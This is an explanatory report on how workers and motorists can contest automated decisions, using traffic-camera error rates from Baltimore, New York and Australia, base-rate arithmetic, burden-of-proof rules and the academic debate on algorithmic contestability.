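# Contesting and correcting automated decisions about workers: lessons from traffic cameras

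## What does it take to contest an automated decision about a worker?

Employers and work platforms (companies such as Uber that hand out jobs through an app) use software to judge workers. The software draws on cameras, location data, customer ratings and identity checks, and its findings can lead to a warning, suspension or dismissal. For app workers, a common sanction is deactivation, the temporary or permanent loss of access to the app. Some findings are wrong, and contesting one means getting somebody to review the decision and undo it if necessary. Traffic authorities have faced the same problem for decades, because they also rely on machines to accuse people, using speed cameras, bus-lane cameras and, more recently, phone-detection cameras.

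In an invented example, Maya drives a van for a parcel company. At 2:10 one Tuesday afternoon, while driving in slow traffic, she picks up a black glasses case from the dashboard. Her phone stays in its holder all afternoon, but a camera in the cab uploads a short clip labelled "handheld phone". That evening she cannot log in and gets a message that the company has suspended her for breaking its safety policy.

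### From the camera to the suspension

Eight stages lie between the glasses case and a fair outcome: measurement, flag, human review, notice, sanction, challenge, remedy, and repair of the system. Every system of this kind has these stages in some form.

Measurement can fail because the picture is dark, or because the company's log attaches it to the wrong driver when two people share a van. Less obviously, the camera may keep too little footage. *How distracted driving cameras improve fleet safety*, a page by Geotab, which sells such systems, explains that most professional fleet cameras save a clip only when the software detects unsafe behaviour or a sensor registers a jolt. The raw data, meaning the original sensor readings behind an alert, may therefore cover only a few seconds. If Maya opened the case and put her glasses on half a minute later, there may be no recording of it.

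The software estimates how likely it is that the object in the picture is a phone, and flags the picture when the estimate passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. A lower threshold catches more phones but also mistakes more glasses cases for phones.

Human review can remove many of these errors before they hurt anyone. Queensland's roadside cameras use AI to look for phones and unfastened seatbelts. In 2024 the AI made 208.4 million assessments, of which 2.7 million went to staff at the outside vendor that runs the cameras, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). Those staff passed 137,000 to the state revenue office, where two people examine each potential offence, and the office issued 114,000 fines, including some that it later withdrew. The vendor's staff therefore stopped about 19 in 20 of the cases that the AI put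 forward. The auditors note that the high volume of review lets people check more of the AI's output while its accuracy improves, so the ratio partly reflects caution. Still, an employer who acted directly on flags from a system tuned like this one would mostly punish people whom a reviewer would have cleared. Review can also fail, for instance if the reviewer has three seconds per clip or assumes that the AI's label is right.

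Maya's notice did not contain the clip. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig workers in India, reports the same complaint about one-line "policy violation" banners that show no evidence, and adds that the appeal is hidden several taps deep with no clear deadline. It proposes that every deactivation notice show the exact policy clause, the timestamped evidence and an appeal button on one screen. Motorists in New South Wales already have something similar, since they can look up the photograph online through the NSW Government's *View a camera image of your offence*.

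A correct finding can still lead to the wrong sanction. In Queensland, a design fault added double demerit points (marks that count towards losing a licence) to the records of 1,842 drivers. Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* quotes the state's then transport minister, Mark Bailey, who insisted that the cameras had recorded every offence correctly and that the fines were sound. The equivalent for Maya would be a suspension when the company's policy prescribes a warning.

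The Australian motoring site carsales reports that a driver in New South Wales was fined about A$400 for holding a phone that was in fact his sunglasses case. He looked at the image online and sent in photographs of the case and of the phone holder on his air vent, and the authority dropped the fine. An expert quoted by the site warns that such reviews usually succeed only for drivers with ten years of clean driving records. By contrast, one Amazon delivery driver said that when the delivery firms employing the drivers asked Amazon for the images behind flagged events, nobody replied. Those events lowered drivers' weekly safety scores, according to a Motherboard report preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases.

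Some people, unlike Maya, have a second camera and can bring their own evidence. A Los Angeles couple are fighting a $293 bus-lane ticket with dashcam video that they say shows them turning into a garage (Silva, 2026, *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket*).

Even if she wins and is back at work on Friday, the remedy is incomplete unless the company also pays her for the lost days and corrects her safety score. Reversing a decision can leave other claims unresolved. *Ford and Aramark sued by ex-worker* (Bureau of AI, 2026) describes a 2026 lawsuit by an electrician whom Ford dismissed for allegedly stealing a $1.95 cookie. Ford later reversed the dismissal, but the electrician is still seeking more than $75,000 for defamation.

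Satisfied complainants have least reason to pursue the repair stage. If nobody tells the vendor about the glasses case, the next driver who picks one up will get the same message. Queensland has a channel for reporting such errors. According to the Queensland Audit Office, weekly audits compare the AI's results with human assessments, and the transport department passes feedback from the revenue office on to the vendor.

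### Terms for error and proof

Maya's alert was a false positive, meaning that the system flagged a breach when there was none. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast makes the same error, and it can illustrate three terms that people often confuse. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that are flagged, such as one in every hundred evenings of ordinary cooking. The base rate is how common real fires are across all evenings, which is very rare. The share of penalties that are wrong corresponds to the share of alarms with no fire behind them. In most kitchens that is nearly all of them, even though the alarm stays silent on 99 out of 100 harmless evenings. Maya can therefore learn little from a vendor's advertised 1% false positive rate about whether her suspension is likely to be sound, because that also depends on how many drivers really use their phones.

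The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if nobody can establish the facts. If a landlord wants to keep a deposit because of a stain and bears the burden, the tenant gets the money back when it remains unclear who made the stain. Public bodies that impose penalties normally carry this burden. In cases before the Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal, according to its *Burden of proof* guide, the agency must prove that the notice names the right person, that this person committed the violation, and that the agency set the penalty according to the regulations. The accused does not have to submit any evidence.

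The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. Outside criminal law it is usually the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Cooper (2016), in *The Burden and the Standard of Proof*, recalls an example from the English judge Lord Hoffmann. Persuading someone that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness takes better evidence than persuading them it was an alsatian, although the standard is the same. Base rates matter for a similar reason. If very few drivers on Maya's routes handle a phone at the wheel, a blurred dark rectangle should not persuade anyone that a driver was doing so.

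A rebuttable presumption is a claim that a decision-maker accepts as true unless the other side disproves it. A library presumes that the cardholder borrowed the book unless the cardholder shows that the card was stolen. Traffic law in many places similarly presumes that a car's owner was driving. New Zealand's Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Pecuniary penalties* guidance accepts that there may be good reasons to place a burden on the defendant for a defence, for example where the enforcing agency would face serious difficulty or significant expense in proving the matter. Maya's company has passed no such rule, but if it treats every flag as correct until the driver disproves it, it has adopted a presumption without having to give a reason.

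### Explanation, recourse and contestability

Contestability is a person's practical ability to have a decision about them re-examined and reversed. If the company answers Maya's complaint by telling her that the software detected a dark rectangular object in her right hand, she has an explanation but is still suspended. The company might instead offer her a safety course, after which her score will recover. Researchers call this recourse, which is information about how to get a better result next time. But to accept the offer, Maya has to act as if she had been on the phone.

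Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which takes the decision as valid, from contestability, which starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong and looks for evidence. They also use a little notation to set out why a good explanation would not be enough to win a challenge.

Let y be 1 if Maya was using her phone and 0 if she was not. The company's principle is to punish phone use and nothing else, so the correct decision is y. The company cannot observe y directly, so its rule is to flag her when p(x), the true probability of phone use given the image's features x, is greater than a threshold τ. In practice it has only an estimate of that probability, p̂, and a recorded version of the features, x̃, that may contain mistakes, so it flags her when p̂(x̃) > τ.

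The image may not justify the flag, or it may really look like phone use even though the driver was not using a phone (y = 0). A company that sets τ at 0.9 has accepted some errors of the second kind in advance, because even with perfectly accurate probabilities, up to one flag in ten could fall on an innocent driver.

Common explanation tools work by probing how the output changes when the input changes slightly. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, might reveal that a pale glasses case would have raised no alert. That looks damning. Freiesleben and colleagues show that it proves less than it seems to: together with common sense about what ought to matter, it can establish that the software errs somewhere in the neighbourhood of Maya's case, which leaves open whether it erred in hers. They identify three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision:

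- incorrect feature values, such as a log that puts Maya in the van when a colleague was driving;
- predictive multiplicity, where other models with equally good support disagree about her clip;
- neglected overruling evidence, such as a phone record showing that the handset was locked at ten past two.

Of these, overruling evidence gives her the strongest grounds, because it bears on whether she used the phone at all. But the argument assumes that the company wants to live up to its own principles. The company holds the logs and the models, and Freiesleben and colleagues themselves say that decision makers often have little incentive to supply evidence against their own decisions.

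People disagree about how much the word "contestability" should cover. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines it narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be reversed. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but not necessarily to overturn the decision. A photograph of the glasses case might be enough to trigger a review.

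Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) ask for much more in *Contestable AI by Design*. They define a contestable system as one that is open to human intervention throughout its life, during design as well as after a decision. Their framework has five features, including human review on request and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system, and six development practices, including quality assurance after deployment and third-party oversight. A "human in the loop" is not enough for them unless that human and the affected person can exchange arguments about the case. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a speculative design study, applies the same definition to camera cars in a city.

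Huang and Grote object that the broad definition includes the question of whether anyone should use the system at all. Experts have to answer that from the system's overall track record, and an individual needs different information to fight her own case. This seems right, since an accuracy audit of the whole fleet will not get Maya back into her van by Friday. But the narrow account has two weaknesses. For simplicity, it assumes a fully automated decision, which leaves out the reviewer who may have passed her clip with little scrutiny. It also relies on the person affected to detect the error, and Maya has never seen the clip.

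Evidence from real disputes is a reason to keep part of the broad view. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build or use AI. It describes long exchanges in which institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the means of challenge or made concessions to gain time. Some challengers obtained restitution for one person. Others changed the system, as when British students forced the government to withdraw the algorithm that had set their A-level (school-leaving) grades. These outcomes show that reversing a decision for one person is a separate achievement from fixing the system for everyone else. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so we cannot infer from them how often an ordinary complaint like Maya's succeeds.

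### Why compare workers with motorists?

Traffic enforcement operates on such a large scale that even rare errors produce many cases. London authorities issued 9,462,185 penalty notices in 2024–25, including parking notices (Moran, 2025, *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually*). A fault in one notice in a thousand would affect more than 9,000 of them.

The rules are public too, and courts interpret them openly. SHRM's *California employers review cellphone policy after court decision* describes the case of Porter, a California driver who argued that the state's ban covered only talking and listening on a handheld phone. An appellate panel agreed with him, but the Court of Appeal reinstated his conviction and held that just looking at an app on a handheld phone counts as use. Maya may be unable to find out what her company's software counts as use, or who decided it.

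Motorists can also take their case to someone who does not work for the authority that fined them. In Wales and in England outside London, the adjudicators of the Traffic Penalty Tribunal are independent office holders. The tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) publishes the outcomes of appeals and records that the tribunal completes a quarter of its cases within 7 days and over 40% within 14. Anyone can use these outcomes to calculate a reversal rate, the share of decided appeals in which the sanction is cancelled. London's hearings are open to the public, according to London Tribunals' *The Environment and Traffic Adjudicators* (2025). Auditors also publish their findings, some of which are critical of the authorities. The Queensland Audit Office, for example, reported that the transport department had never carried out a full ethical risk assessment of its cameras.

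Automated decisions about workers differ from traffic fines in how soon they can cause hardship and in who hears the appeal. A seatbelt fine in New South Wales is A$410 and three demerit points, according to the NSW Government's *Seatbelt cameras reveal alarming rate of offences*, and most drivers who pay one can still go to work the next morning. A suspended delivery driver loses income from the first day, so even an appeal that takes two weeks, which is quick for a tribunal, may come too late for the driver to pay the rent. A traffic authority is a public body with an independent adjudicator above it, whereas an employer or platform typically writes the rule, holds the footage and hears the first appeal itself. Uber and Instacart both say that humans review appeals against deactivation, as Tech Times UK's *Gig Workers Turn to ChatGPT to Fight Uber and Instacart Account Deactivations* (2026)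 reports, but those reviewers work for the company that made the decision.

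## How often do traffic cameras accuse the wrong driver?

Nobody has a reliable general figure. Baltimore, in the US state of Maryland, comes closest, because an engineering firm there tried to check whether tickets the city had already issued were correct. Most other official figures measure something else, such as how many images reviewers rejected or how many fines an authority later cancelled. Even Baltimore's published error rates for 2012 range from under 0.25% to over 10%.

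### Baltimore's speed cameras

In 2012 Xerox State and Local Solutions ran Baltimore's 83 speed cameras under contract. The cameras produced roughly 700,000 tickets in the fiscal year, at $40 each. City officials repeatedly said the error rate was below 0.25 per cent, according to *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014).

The two reporters worked for The Baltimore Sun, which had checked the official claim by calculating cars' speeds from the photographs on their tickets (Broadwater and Calvert, 2012, *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*). Each ticket carried two time-stamped photographs, and where the road had clear markings, the newspaper could measure how far the car had travelled between them. A car that covers 22 feet in half a second is doing 30 mph, whatever the radar recorded. The Sun found wrong readings at seven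 cameras this way. One speeding ticket was for a Mazda that both photographs and a video clip showed stopped at a red light.

In December 2012 Xerox told a mayoral task force that five of the cameras had an error rate of 5.2% and that it had taken them out of use. It blamed "radar effects" that high-sided trucks can cause, and said the remaining cameras were wrong less than 0.5% of the time. The five cameras had issued at least 15,000 tickets. At 5.2%, about 780 of those would have been wrong, but the city's transportation director spoke of voiding or refunding about 350.

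The city then hired URS Corp., an engineering consultancy, partly to review how accurate the system had been under Xerox. URS examined nearly 1,000 tickets from 37 of the 83 cameras on one random day in 2012. It confirmed about 64% of them, judged more than 10% to be wrong, and called another 26% questionable. Broadwater and Calvert do not explain what made a ticket questionable, but presumably URS could neither confirm nor refute it. If so, the share of wrong tickets in the sample was between about 10% and 36%.

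The Sun applied the 10% error rate to the whole year and arrived at 70,000 wrong tickets, worth $2.8 million. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the day was typical and that the 37 cameras resembled the other 46. The city also stood to gain from a high error rate, because it was negotiating a settlement with Xerox at the time. Its chief lawyer later said that the audit had "figured prominently" in how those talks ended. Even so, half the rate URS found would still be 20 times the rate that officials had been quoting.

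The city received the findings in April 2013 and shut down the whole network within a week. By then another company, Brekford, was running it. Officials told the public that the cameras would stay off until the city could vouch for their accuracy, but they did not disclose the error rate, and they refused the city council's requests for the audit. The city's lawyer argued that releasing it would breach a confidentiality clause in the settlement with Xerox. The Sun obtained a leaked copy and published the results in January 2014. The mayor's office then called the audit "inconclusive", according to WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials*.

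Officials said they had voided or refunded the tickets they believed were obvious errors. Councilman Carl Stokes wanted the city to cancel every ticket and repay everyone. The city's narrower policy seems to have done nothing for drivers whose tickets URS would have called questionable.

Changing the contractor had not solved the problem. A city council committee reviewed 38,101 documents and reported in 2015. *Baltimore, Maryland Looks To Revive Traffic Cameras*, an article on TheNewspaper.com, a site critical of camera enforcement, summarises its findings. Brekford had issued some tickets without time stamps, which would have made the Sun's check impossible. City managers had pressed the company to start producing tickets, saying the city was losing a million dollars a month. They had also discussed a bonus that Brekford could earn even if it issued up to 250 wrong tickets a month. The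 committee put most of the blame on the city and its vendor having too few people for the volume of tickets. In 2012, according to the police department, one officer typically reviewed 1,000 to 1,200 tickets a day.

### The 24,237 "bogus tickets" of 2018

Baltimore later restarted its speed cameras with a new contractor, American Traffic Solutions. In December 2018 TheNewspaper.com ran the headline *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets* and reported an error rate of at least 2.9%. The figures come from the Baltimore Department of Audits' *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System*, which covers the ten months to April 2018, but they mean something quite different in the audit.

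Of the 24,237 cases in the headline, 24,226 were potential violations that city staff or police officers rejected during review, before any ticket went out. Only 11 came from the ombudsman, who deals with tickets that drivers have received. Even those 11 don't show how often drivers are wrongly ticketed, because they include only complaints that the ombudsman upheld.

The auditors did not endorse the 2.9% figure either. The transport department had first told them that it had no error reports, then produced the table in response to their criticism that it kept none. Maryland law defines an erroneous violation as a *potential* violation that is apparently inaccurate because of a technical variable under the contractor's control. The contractor owes damages if such errors exceed 5% in a calendar year. The auditors objected that the ombudsman's 11 cases did not fit this definition because they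 concerned tickets already issued.

The total of 810,606 "violations" is also puzzling. The department described the percentage as "per citations mailed", but the $7.1 million the city collected in speed-camera fines equals only about 178,000 payments of $40. Either most drivers had not paid, or the total includes cases that never became tickets.

The auditors reached no conclusion on whether the cameras measured speed correctly. The contract provided for annual calibration checks from July 2017, but the first one took place in July 2018, after the audit period had ended.

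### New York's audit of rejected cases

New York City's programme is far larger, with 5.7 million speed-camera notices in 2022. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) gives an error rate of 11.7%, but these mistakes mostly worked in drivers' favour, so the rate is not comparable to the similar one URS found in Baltimore.

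The contractor is again American Traffic Solutions, now called Verra Mobility. It screens all speeding events before city staff see them, and rejected 36.6% in 2022 and 41.5% in the first half of 2023. The auditors drew 195 events at random from the 424,528 that Verra had rejected over about six weeks. They found that Verra had misapplied the city's criteria in 12 cases and had no records to support its decision in another 11, which together make up the 11.7%.

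The Comptroller also concluded that the city issued notices accurately. But the auditors describe testing samples of rejected events, crashes, camera sites and calibration certificates, and no sample of issued notices. The audit doesn't give the percentage of tickets that were wrong, so it cannot show whether New York's cameras are better or worse than Baltimore's were.

The largest category of rejections in New York was missing or temporary number plates, with 748,468 cases in six months. Most of those drivers were probably speeding, but the city could not identify them. A rejected case is therefore not necessarily a false positive, and this also applies to Baltimore's 24,226 rejected cases.

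### Phone and seatbelt cameras in Australia

Phone and seatbelt cameras rely on software to interpret pictures, and human reviewers discard most of what it flags. In Queensland, the vendor's staff discarded about 19 in 20 of the cases the software flagged in 2024. Based on the Queensland Audit Office's figures, reviewers at the state revenue office then dropped about 17% of the cases that reached them.

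The state of Victoria sends a much larger share of its pictures to human reviewers. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), covers 31.4 million vehicles that the cameras photographed between July 2023 and September 2025. For every 1,000 vehicles, the software passed 147 images to reviewers, the reviewers passed 7 to the police, and the police fined 6 drivers. The reviewers and police together screened out about 96% of what the software had flagged. The auditors judged that the process reduces the risk of incorrect fines. They also found that the responsible department relied on the contractor's unverified data for some measures of the contractor's performance.

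Collis (2026), in *AI road cameras rake in $100m as drivers fight fines*, reports that in the first year of seatbelt enforcement in New South Wales the AI flagged 85,328 potential offences and the state issued 72,104 fines, which means that reviewers rejected about 15.5%. It seems more likely that the 85,328 counts only images that had passed an earlier check than that it counts everything the software flagged. The cameras checked 140 million vehicles in that year, according to the NSW Government's *Buckle up*, so if 85,328 was the number of raw flags, the software flagged about 6 vehicles in every 10,000, against 1,470 in Victoria. If there was an earlier check, the 15.5% should be compared with the 17% rejected at Queensland's final stage and the roughly one in seven that Victoria's police reject, and it does not show that New South Wales has better software. Collis also gives a total of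 more than 126,000 seatbelt fines for what appears to be the same year, and does not reconcile it with the 72,104.

Whatever the exact count, those reviewers stopped more than 13,000 accusations. WhichCar, an Australian motoring site, reports that the state's transport agency has proposed scrapping the human check and letting the software issue penalties.

Some wrong fines get past the reviewers, and the only official record of them is the number that authorities later cancel. *Driver uses loophole to beat AI camera* (McCowen, 2026) reports that New South Wales cancelled 8,569 phone fines in 2024, about 5.5% of the total. Western Australia issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines after its cameras began operating in October 2025. By mid-April, 3,381 drivers had challenged their fines and the state had withdrawn 2,043, according to 4X4 Australia's *Heavy handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in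 WA amid wave of appeals*. That is 60% of the challenged fines but about 4% of all fines issued.

Neither percentage is the share of fines that were wrong. Many people pay a fine without looking closely at the picture, so cancellations miss some errors. Cancellations can also reflect leniency rather than error. Western Australia's transport minister said drivers could appeal on the grounds of "exceptional circumstances" (McArthur, 2026, *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny*), and a driver with such circumstances may well have committed the offence.

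Court figures from Queensland are even harder to interpret. In the first 13 months the state issued 56,342 seatbelt notices, and drivers took about 1,265 of them to court. A minister's answer to Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 1407* (2022) shows that 684 cases had finished by early December 2022. Of those, 347 ended in a conviction, 2 ended in an acquittal, and prosecutors withdrew the other 335, so nearly half ended without a conviction. The minister gave no reasons for the withdrawals, and drivers who go to court are likely to have better cases than those who pay.

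### Four kinds of error

These programmes go wrong in four different ways, and a check that finds one kind of error can miss the others entirely.

Wrong measurement means that the sensor or the software misreads what happened. This happened when trucks disturbed Baltimore's radar, and it happens when software mistakes other objects for phones. VAGO's report includes an example supplied by the contractor, a picture of a wallet. Bright light can make seatbelts hard to see in camera images. QCCL's *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences*, from a Queensland civil liberties group, complains of images clearly affected by glare or reflection. McArthur describes a driver in Western Australia who was fined A$550 and says that sunlight had made her belt look white, so that it blended into her top in the black-and-white photograph. A second measurement of the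 same event, such as the *Baltimore Sun*'s distance-and-time check, can expose a wrong measurement.

Wrong configuration means that the reading is right but somebody has set up the system with the wrong speed limit, zone, date or operating hours. One of the New York events that Verra wrongly rejected fell outside the old hours of 6am to 10pm, although the cameras had been running around the clock since August 2022. That mistake helped the driver, but an outdated speed limit would harm everyone who passed. Baltimore switched off five cameras in 2012 after people questioned whether their sites, near colleges, hospitals and preschools, counted as school zones under state law, which a photograph of the car could not show. In Victoria a team leader separately checks each camera session, including whether the camera was in the right place, and rejects the images if it was not. Configuration errors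 have one advantage for correction, because whoever finds one can cancel every penalty it affected.

A system can also attach a real breach to the wrong vehicle or person. During a trial of phone cameras in Adelaide, the system assigned violations to the wrong vehicles when cars overtook or slowed down in the detection zone, according to 7NEWS's *Adelaide Drivers at Risk of Incorrect Fines from Mobile Phone Detection Cameras* (2024). When someone commits a violation in a stolen car, the camera reads the plate correctly but the ticket goes to the victim of the theft. Baltimore cancels such tickets.

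The last kind is missing context, where the camera records the scene correctly but a fact outside the picture means the driver is not to blame. Hugo Burton, a Queensland driver, was fined because his passenger had slipped a seatbelt under an arm during the journey. A magistrate dismissed the case because the prosecution had not ruled out that Burton honestly and reasonably believed the belt was properly on. Baltimore's list of reasons for cancelling tickets includes funeral processions and unmarked police cars on their way to emergencies.

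A vendor's accuracy figure may be honest and still cover only errors of measurement, leaving out those caused by missing context. Vendors normally test image software by comparing its output with people's labels for the same images. In such a test, the software's reading of Burton's picture would count as correct, because the belt was in the wrong place. The test would also miss a wrong date in the settings or a stolen car.

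### Errors cluster in particular devices

The URS audit's most useful finding is that error rates varied widely between cameras. Of the 37 cameras in the sample, 12 had no errors and 13 had error rates of 10% or more. One on Caton Avenue was wrong in 35% of cases, one on Eastern Avenue in 45% and one on Loch Raven Boulevard in 58%. These percentages are imprecise, because 1,000 tickets spread evenly over 37 cameras is only about 27 each, and with so few tickets a figure of 58% could be off by almost 20 percentage points either way. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why 12 cameras had no errors while another was wrong more than half the time.

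New York's rejections followed a similar pattern. In December 2022, one camera in Brooklyn recorded 1,031 speeding events, and the system rejected 950 of them. Another in Queens recorded 702, which led to just 13 notices. Most of the rejections carried the label "no vehicle present", and Verra admitted that it had been applying that criterion incorrectly. At the time, the city's transport department could see only summaries of the rejections by category, not which locations they came from.

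An average error rate hides cameras that are often wrong. Imagine 100 cameras that each issue the same number of tickets. On 98 of them, 0.2% of the tickets are wrong, and on the other two, half are. The network's average is 1.2%, which sounds tolerable, but the two bad cameras produce more than four-fifths of the wrong tickets. A driver ticketed by one of them has an even chance of being innocent. An official who weighs that driver's complaint against the network's average will probably disbelieve it.

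The same applies to Maya, the van driver in the earlier example. Her employer's average error rate matters less to her than whether the camera in her own van has a history of false alerts. She can find that out only if somebody records the outcome of each alert by device.

### Why "99.9% accurate" says little

As with the smoke alarm in the previous section, even a camera that works equally well everywhere can produce a large share of wrong accusations if few people break the rule. Suppose that a million vehicles pass a camera that detects 95% of real breaches and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table compares two base rates:

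| | 1% of drivers in breach | 0.2% of drivers in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaches | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Real breaches flagged | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Innocent drivers flagged | 990 | 998 |
| Total flags | 10,490 | 2,898 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9.4% | 34.4% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 99.85% | 99.89% |

The number of innocent drivers hardly changes between the columns. What changes is the number of guilty ones among whom they appear. In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

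f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d·b].

Base rates in this range do occur. Transport for NSW's *NSW Automated Enforcement Camera Programs* (2024) reports that cameras caught 1 driver in 82 (1.2%) using a phone illegally during a pilot in 2019, and that by 2022 only 1 in 585 drivers checked (0.17%) received a penalty. These are detection rates, so they only approximate how many drivers really used a phone. For the same imaginary camera, the formula gives 8% and 38% as the share of flags that are wrong. An individual flag is therefore weaker evidence when fewer drivers break the rule, even if the camera hasn't changed, and the same is true for an employer whose drivers are careful.

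People in New South Wales check the flags, so the 38% is not an estimate of wrong fines there. If reviewers clear nine out of ten innocent drivers and keep every real breach, the wrong share in the right-hand column falls from 34% to 5%. Experiments have tested whether reviewers are that accurate.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic for software that reads images. Victoria fines 6 of every 1,000 drivers. If those 6 are the only ones in breach, the software wrongly flags 141 of the other 994, a false positive rate of about 14%. The same calculation for Queensland gives about 1.2% of assessments. Both estimates are rough because reviewers also reject blurred pictures of real offences.

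The bottom row of the table shows the problem with quoting accuracy. A vendor could round both figures to 99.9%, yet accuracy rises slightly as the share of wrong flags more than triples. This happens because most of the camera's decisions are correct decisions not to flag someone who did nothing wrong. In the right-hand column, a camera that never flagged anyone would be 99.8% accurate.

### What each published figure divides by

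The Sun's own account of Xerox's admission shows how easily denominators slip. It said at one point that the five faulty cameras had wrongly ticketed about one in 20 *passing* vehicles. The cameras had issued some 15,000 tickets, so even if every one was wrong, only about 300,000 vehicles could have passed all five of them, which is perhaps a few weeks of traffic on busy city streets. The 5.2% must surely have referred to tickets. The main figures in this section compare as follows:

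| Published figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, 2012: over 10% | Tickets that URS judged wrong | Sampled tickets that the city had issued |
| Baltimore, 2017–18: 2.9% | Almost entirely cases that reviewers stopped | "Total violations", possibly tickets mailed |
| New York, 2022: 11.7% | Wrong or undocumented rejections | Sampled events that the contractor had rejected |
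| New South Wales seatbelts, first year: 15.5% | Cases that reviewers rejected | Cases flagged, probably after an earlier sift |
| New South Wales phones, 2024: 5.5% | Fines that the state cancelled | Phone fines issued |
| Western Australia, 2025–26: 60% | Fines that the state withdrew | Fines that drivers challenged |

Only the first row measures the share of penalties that are wrong, which required an outside firm to recheck tickets whose recipients had mostly not complained. None of the rows gives a false positive rate, which is the share of innocent drivers passing a camera who are flagged. In February 2025 a member of Queensland's parliament asked the transport minister for that figure from the accuracy tests of the state's seatbelt cameras. The minister's reply, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), contained no number and referred the question to the Treasurer.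 The transport department had already told QCCL that it could not release the camera supplier's commercially sensitive information.

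## Who has to prove what when a camera accuses a driver?

Drivers who cannot find out how often a camera errs would still have some protection if the authority had to prove that the camera was working properly on the day, but the authority often has to prove much less. For a penalty to be fair, the reading must be right, the conduct must have broken a rule, and the person paying must be the one responsible. Legislators and courts have reduced what the authority must prove on each of these points, which leaves the driver with work that the authority would otherwise have had to do.

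American courts divide the burden of proof into a burden of production and a burden of persuasion, and how much a car's owner must do to contest an accusation depends on which one she has. Suppose she says that her sister was driving. If she has only the burden of production, she must offer some evidence, such as her own testimony, and the authority must then prove her wrong. If she has the burden of persuasion, she must convince the judge, and she loses if the judge cannot decide whom to believe.

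### Is the reading right?

In March 2009 a red-light camera in Inglewood, California, photographed Carmen Goldsmith's car at a junction. Data printed on the first picture gave her speed as 53 mph and showed that the light had been red for 0.27 seconds. The only witness at her trial was Dean Young, a police investigator. The court fined her $436. She appealed, arguing that a technician from Redflex, the company that maintained the system, should have had to testify about how it worked.

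In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the Supreme Court of California upheld the conviction. The court held that photographs are admissible if there is enough evidence to find that they are what the prosecution says they are. Young's account of the system was enough together with the photographs themselves, which showed the car before and after the line, with the light red both times. Doubts about accuracy can reduce the weight a trial judge gives such photographs, but do not make them inadmissible.

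The prosecution could also rely on two statutory presumptions that printed images and data accurately represent what the computer has stored. The court read these narrowly, as establishing in effect only that the printing went properly. If a driver produces evidence that a printout is unreliable, the prosecution has to prove that the printout is accurate, and in any case it must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The English presumption that computers work properly, notorious since the Post Office Horizon prosecutions, goes much further.

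Goldsmith also objected that the printed data were hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court by someone the defence cannot question. California defines a statement as something a person expresses. Nobody was watching the junction when the camera took its pictures, so nobody had made a statement. The data were therefore not hearsay, and the constitutional right to confront witnesses did not apply either.

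This leaves drivers free to argue that a reading is wrong, but with little evidence to use. Goldsmith pointed out that people in traffic court rarely have lawyers and cannot spend thousands of dollars on experts. The court answered that they can summon witnesses, demand documents and cross-examine. They can, but even a driver certain of her innocence would lose money by hiring an expert to fight a $436 fine. Cross-examination also takes expertise. When Goldsmith's lawyer asked Young when the system had last been calibrated, he replied that "there is no calibration of this [photo] system". The judges took him to mean only the connection between the camera and the traffic signal. They noted that the lawyer had asked nothing further, but a driver without a lawyer would hardly have known what to ask next.

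In California, police must approve every camera ticket, and contracts signed since 2004 cannot pay the camera supplier by the ticket. But a city may let the supplier inspect its own equipment and certify that it is calibrated and working.

### Did the conduct break the rule?

An accurate camera can still record something that was not an offence. In Goldsmith's case, this depended on how long the yellow light lasted. State standards required at least 3.9 seconds on a 40 mph road. Young checked the timing every month, and his tests before and after the incident gave averages of 4.11 and 4.03 seconds. The camera took the first photograph so soon after the light turned red that, if the yellow had been 0.3 seconds shorter than the minimum, the light should still have been yellow.

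In this case, the prosecution supplied the evidence through someone who had gone to look. In a speeding case discussed below, a German officer similarly testified that he had driven past the site to check the speed-limit signs. A calibration certificate would not have settled either point.

Facts that the picture doesn't show are harder for the authority to establish, since often only the driver knows them. In his Queensland seatbelt case, Hugo Burton had to raise his mistaken belief himself, and the prosecution then had to rule it out. It seems sensible to require the driver to point to the missing fact, and for the authority to lose if it cannot answer.

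### Was this the right person?

Many cameras photograph only the back of the car, so the photo identifies the owner but not the driver. The law can make the owner liable no matter who was driving, as parking rules often do. It can presume that the owner was driving unless the owner shows otherwise. Or it can require the owner to name the driver and punish a refusal.

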